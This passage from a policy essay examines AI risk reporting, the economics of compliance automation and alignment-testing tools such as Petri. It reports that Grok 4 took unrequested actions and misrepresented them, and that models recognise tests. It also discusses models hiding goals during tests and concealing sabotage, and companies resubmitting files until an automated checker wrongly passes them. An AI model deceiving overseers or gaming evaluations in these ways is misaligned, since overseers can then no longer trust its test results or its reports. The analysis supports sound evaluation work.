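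Secrecy can solve the problem for one developer but makes it worse for everyone else. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report may have been justified, since the details might have helped competitors build more capable models faster. But evidence about a model's risks often includes information about how its developer made it, so the more a developer protects this evidence, the less other safety researchers can learn from work the developer has already paid for.

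Finally, the failures that matter most have not led to the payments that usually get insurers and courts involved. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so no insurer has paid a claim for it, and no judge has had to decide what a careful developer should have done to prevent it. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to change behaviour for a while. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But they were responding to particular failures, and the effect could fade if a year passes without another.

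### Does compliance take safety researchers away from research?

Some people worry that compliance could reduce the amount of alignment research, because the people best able to write a report on loss of control are the researchers who study it. Samuel Bowman and Fabien Roger helped write Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and Evan Hubinger was one of its internal reviewers. All three are well known for alignment research and could have spent that time on experiments.

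How much risk reports reduce a company's safety research depends on how many safety researchers it has. If ten of them each spend four weeks on a report, and the company writes two reports a year, that takes 80 weeks of work, or about 1.7 full-time researchers. A company with 100 safety researchers would lose less than 2% of its capacity, while one with ten would lose about 17%. The laws on frontier developers mostly cover large companies, but some of those have small safety teams and would lose the largest share of their capacity.

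Much of this time may not be wasted. To write its August report, Anthropic had to state its argument claim by claim and list what might be wrong with it. That helped METR identify the weakest parts, which are good candidates for further research. The Code also accepts work with deliberately misaligned models as part of a risk assessment, so a researcher's experiment can sometimes also meet a legal duty. The time is more likely to be wasted when several regulators want the same information in different formats, or when Illinois's quarterly summaries have nothing new to report.

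The shortage of people also affects evaluators. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruitment, especially because AI companies had raised their pay so sharply. If new rules lead developers to hire more staff for risk reports, they may recruit them from METR or Apollo, which would weaken outside checks. METR also has to choose between reviewing companies' documents and developing better tests. In its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, which it had not made for the review. If METR had not had time for such work, its reviewers would have had to rely more on what Anthropic told them.

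Higher demand could also bring more people into the field, as Soder and Oueslati expected, but probably not quickly. In the short run, extra compliance work probably takes some time away from research. Developers could show how much by publishing the hours their safety researchers spend on reports, but the frontier-model laws don't require them to.

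## Does compliance demand pay for automating safety research or for automating paperwork?

If software did routine compliance work, safety researchers could get some of their time back. But the companies selling it automate whatever earns them money, which may not be the work researchers most want to hand over.

### Which tasks are worth automating

Suppose a tool costs €2 million to build and saves €5,000 of labour on each assessment. If the seller can charge customers the full saving, it breaks even after 400 assessments. Mistakes raise that number. The tool is worth building if:

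n × (s − e) > F

Here n is the number of jobs, s is the saving on each job, e is the expected cost of errors on each job, and F is the cost of building the tool. If 2% of assessments are wrong and each error costs €100,000, e is €2,000 and the seller needs 667 jobs to break even. If the contract makes the customer pay for errors, the seller can ignore e.

The best tasks to automate are therefore those that many customers repeat in a fixed format and whose results are easy to check. Collecting evidence suits automation well because every SOC 2 auditor wants to know, for example, whether a company closed the accounts of staff who left, and software can look that up. Technical documentation suits it almost as well, because every high-risk system in the EU will need a file with the same nine headings. Software can check that the file is complete, but someone has to examine the system to verify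 the file's contents.

Bias tests are easy to automate once the data is ready. The UK government describes a BSI testing service that uses the international standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. Automating the tests doesn't speed up data collection, which is the slow part because many job applicants don't state their race or sex.

A developer can run the same suite of behavioural tests on every new model, but scoring the results is harder because whether an answer was deceptive is partly a matter of judgement. The suite also becomes less useful as models learn to recognise it.

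Open research questions are the worst fit for compliance spending. Nobody knows the right way to find a goal that a model hides whenever its input looks like a test, so proposed methods can't be checked against a known answer. If a researcher finds a method and publishes it, nobody needs to pay for that research again.

### Software that assembles the evidence

In October 2026 the data governance company Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich start-up whose AI agents work out which rules apply to a system and whether that system's controls work (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*). The agents cover the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. They repeat an assessment whenever the evidence changes, which improves on New York's annual audits. The product can also block an agent's action before it breaks a company's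 policy. Stan says the EU AI Act created this market, and that the software sells because "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin".

Cheaper tools are aimed at start-ups. Aimperia's *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, still in open beta, uses a questionnaire to identify the parts of the Act that apply to a system. Aimperia says a legal audit would cost €10,000 to €50,000, though it has an interest in making audits look expensive.

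Other sellers rely on customers' demands. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance company Scytale put up billboards telling start-ups that their prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). The billboards are advertising, so they don't show how many sales start-ups lose for lack of a report.

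Financial audit may show where the AI assurance market is heading. The start-up Petual has raised $25 million for AI tools that reduce the work of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. More than 50 public companies use its software, according to *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A legal duty can therefore support a software market for decades, but these customers are paying to make compliance less work.

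Some tools collect evidence directly from the AI system. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adapts OSCAL, a format that lets computers read and check security controls, so that software records evidence while a company trains its model. The paper tests this on a credit-scoring model and on software that analyses medical images. A record made during training is harder to fake afterwards than a written description, but someone still has to choose what to record.

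### Can AI judge a compliance file?

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with legal experts at judging compliance with the AI Act. A cheap model wrote 120 extracts from technical files for fictional high-risk systems, with instructions to make about two thirds of them break the Act. Three experts rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and ten models then rated the same extracts.

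The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored 54% of extracts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate. These are 2025 models, so newer ones probably do better. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, and gave one credit-scoring extract scores of 1, 5 and 5.

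The experts also gave the extracts a median realism score of 4 out of 5. A cheap model had therefore written convincing compliance documents for systems that did not exist. A regulator who sees only the file would struggle to tell such a document from a genuine one.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, built agents that read a company's questionnaire answers and identify what is missing. They measured success with the F1 score:

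F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

The score combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the tool finds. The agents scored 0.831, against 0.533 for the best alternative. If the two shares were equal, the agents would miss about 17 of every 100 real gaps and raise about 17 false alarms. The test covered only nine AI systems, and the agents depend on what the company writes in its answers.

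In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that human checkers will be too slow for AI systems that keep changing. They want one program to inspect a system continuously and another to fix whatever the first finds. They point out that wrongly passing a system is more dangerous than wrongly failing it, because nobody repairs a system that has passed. The inspecting program would also need a way to verify information from untrusted suppliers, sometimes without seeing the underlying data, which they say is still an open problem.

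An automated checker also gives companies something to practise on. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of bad files, and a company can rewrite its file and try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The company can then submit the version that passed, without having changed its AI system at all.

A company can also claim to automate compliance when it is mostly filling in templates. In 2026 a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve, an automated-compliance start-up that had reached a valuation of $300 million, of generating fake reports and using auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The founders deny this and call it a smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve,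 removed it from its directory. DeepDelver's original post, *Delve*, also alleged that the product contained almost no AI and relied on pre-filled templates. If the allegations are true, Delve's customers paid for reports that revealed very little about their security, and the companies that relied on those reports didn't notice.

### AI agents that test other models

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of alignment research. A researcher briefly describes a scenario. An "auditor" model plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic says a researcher can explore a hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work.

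Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from an updated version with 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each scenario, producing 362 transcripts for every model tested, and three judges from different companies scored them. The results showed differences between models that would be useful to customers as well as researchers. For example, xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

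Models often notice that Petri is testing them, as they do with other behavioural tests. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested. A drop of that size would take a rate of 40% of transcripts down to about 21%. This counts only the suspicions that models stated, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about any others.

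The changes also caused new problems. The filter sometimes flags messages that are fine or misses ones that aren't. Some models also stopped misbehaving in the more realistic scenarios because the opportunity was too well hidden. A model can therefore look safer because it didn't notice the opportunity.

Petri's scores also can't easily serve as a legal pass mark. They depend on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. A regulator that wanted a pass mark would have to use a fixed set of scenarios, and developers could then train their models on those scenarios.

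Anthropic has reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. Catching a model that hides its intentions is harder and matters more for preventing loss of control.

### Who pays, and why

| Tool | What it automates | Who pays | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| trail ML | Assessing controls, blocking agents' actions | Companies using AI | Law and standards |
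| Aimperia's tool | Finding which parts of the AI Act apply | AI start-ups and their lawyers | Law |
| Scytale | Preparing for SOC 2 | Start-ups selling to businesses | Customers' demands |
| AIUC-1's simulated tests | Attacking a company's agent | Companies selling agents | Insurance and sales |
| Petri | Testing models for misalignment | Anthropic, until it gave the tool away | Research |
| Inspect Evals | Running a shared collection of tests | Largely charitable funders | Safety testing and research |

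Inspect Evals is an open-source collection of tests whose users include METR and the British and American government institutes, which use it to test the most capable models. Its maintainers asked donors on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, for $50,000, less than one engineer's salary, to keep it going while they looked for other income. Anyone can use the tests for free, so each user has little reason to pay for them.

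Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI help pay for shared research through the AI Safety Fund, alongside several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund is a voluntary version of the common fund that would stop each developer waiting for the others to pay. The Forum, which those four companies founded, now manages the AI Safety Fund directly, so researchers who criticise the companies may depend on them for grants.

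### Do tools move between research and compliance?

Anthropic says it has used its research tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic does not cite a legal duty as its reason for building or using Petri, but Petri's results can help with compliance because the Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control.

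Anthropic gave Petri, an AI test tool, to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted people to see the tool's results as neutral, which matters more to regulators and customers than to a researcher testing a hypothesis. The latest version has an add-on that can test a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use, so the same work on making tests realistic helps both researchers and assessors.

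There is less evidence that compliance tools help alignment researchers. Software that fills in the nine headings of an EU file is of little use to them. Records made during training could help them trace where a bad tendency came from, and a log of blocked actions could show what agents attempt in real companies. But these records belong to the customer, whose lawyers may not want to share them.

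### How small this market is beside the demand for capability

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. The British AI assurance market had a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024. These figures can't be compared directly, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers and gross value added doesn't. Anthropic's figure also covers three months of worldwide sales rather than a year in one country.

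It is fairer to compare sales with sales. The British market's sales in 2024 were very roughly £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, or about $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic now takes in that much in about two weeks. Even if the British market has quadrupled since then, its annual sales would be well below a quarter of Anthropic's.

Demand for more capable models also funds safety tools indirectly. Petri's auditors and judges are commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which developers built mainly to sell for other work. Automated alignment testing will probably improve as customers pay for better coding and research agents, even if no regulator asks for it. But the same spending also produces more capable models to test.

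### Does cheaper compliance free experts or end the demand?

Optimists expect automation to make stricter rules affordable. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, and Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, describes the "vanishing costs" of compliance. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500. At the upper estimate, a firm that does 100 assessments a year spends 250 working days on them, and software that cut each one to half a day would free 200 of those days.

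How much this helps research depends on whose time it frees. Lawyers and compliance officers do most of those 200 days of work, and they can't switch to studying hidden goals. Research would gain more directly at frontier developers, where alignment researchers help write the risk reports.

*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests making some rules take effect only once AI tools can reliably do the compliance work. A legislature might, for example, require a test for deception as soon as a tool can run it for less than $10,000 per model. Companies would have a reason to build the tool, because the law would create customers for it. But the legislature would have to decide who judges whether the tool works. If it chose a tool that catches only 20% of deceptive models, the law would still create a large market for that tool.

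Pessimists expect companies to satisfy the rules with cheap documents. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that companies often submit inaccurate or outdated information to regulators, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. AI makes such filings cheaper to write, and a short-staffed regulator may use AI to read them, so no person might examine the system being regulated. In the buyer's rule, a lower C leads more companies to comply but gives them no reason to buy more than the minimum the regulator accepts. If the price of an assessment fell from €7,500 to €500, assessors would need 15 times as many customers to earn the same revenue, and would have less to spend on better methods.

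The pessimists' account better describes what companies sell today. The products that cite a law mostly help customers organise evidence and documents, while Petri and Inspect Evals depend on a developer's own budget and on donors. AIUC-1 is a partial exception, because companies seeking insurance or sales pay for tests of how their agents behave. Regulators could encourage more such spending by asking for results that a company can get only by running its system.

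Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that they can monitor systems continuously and others can repeat their work. But they would also let auditors choose their own measures, which makes audits harder to turn into a standard product. They look to philanthropists, governments and frontier AI companies to fund the research behind their two highest levels of assurance.
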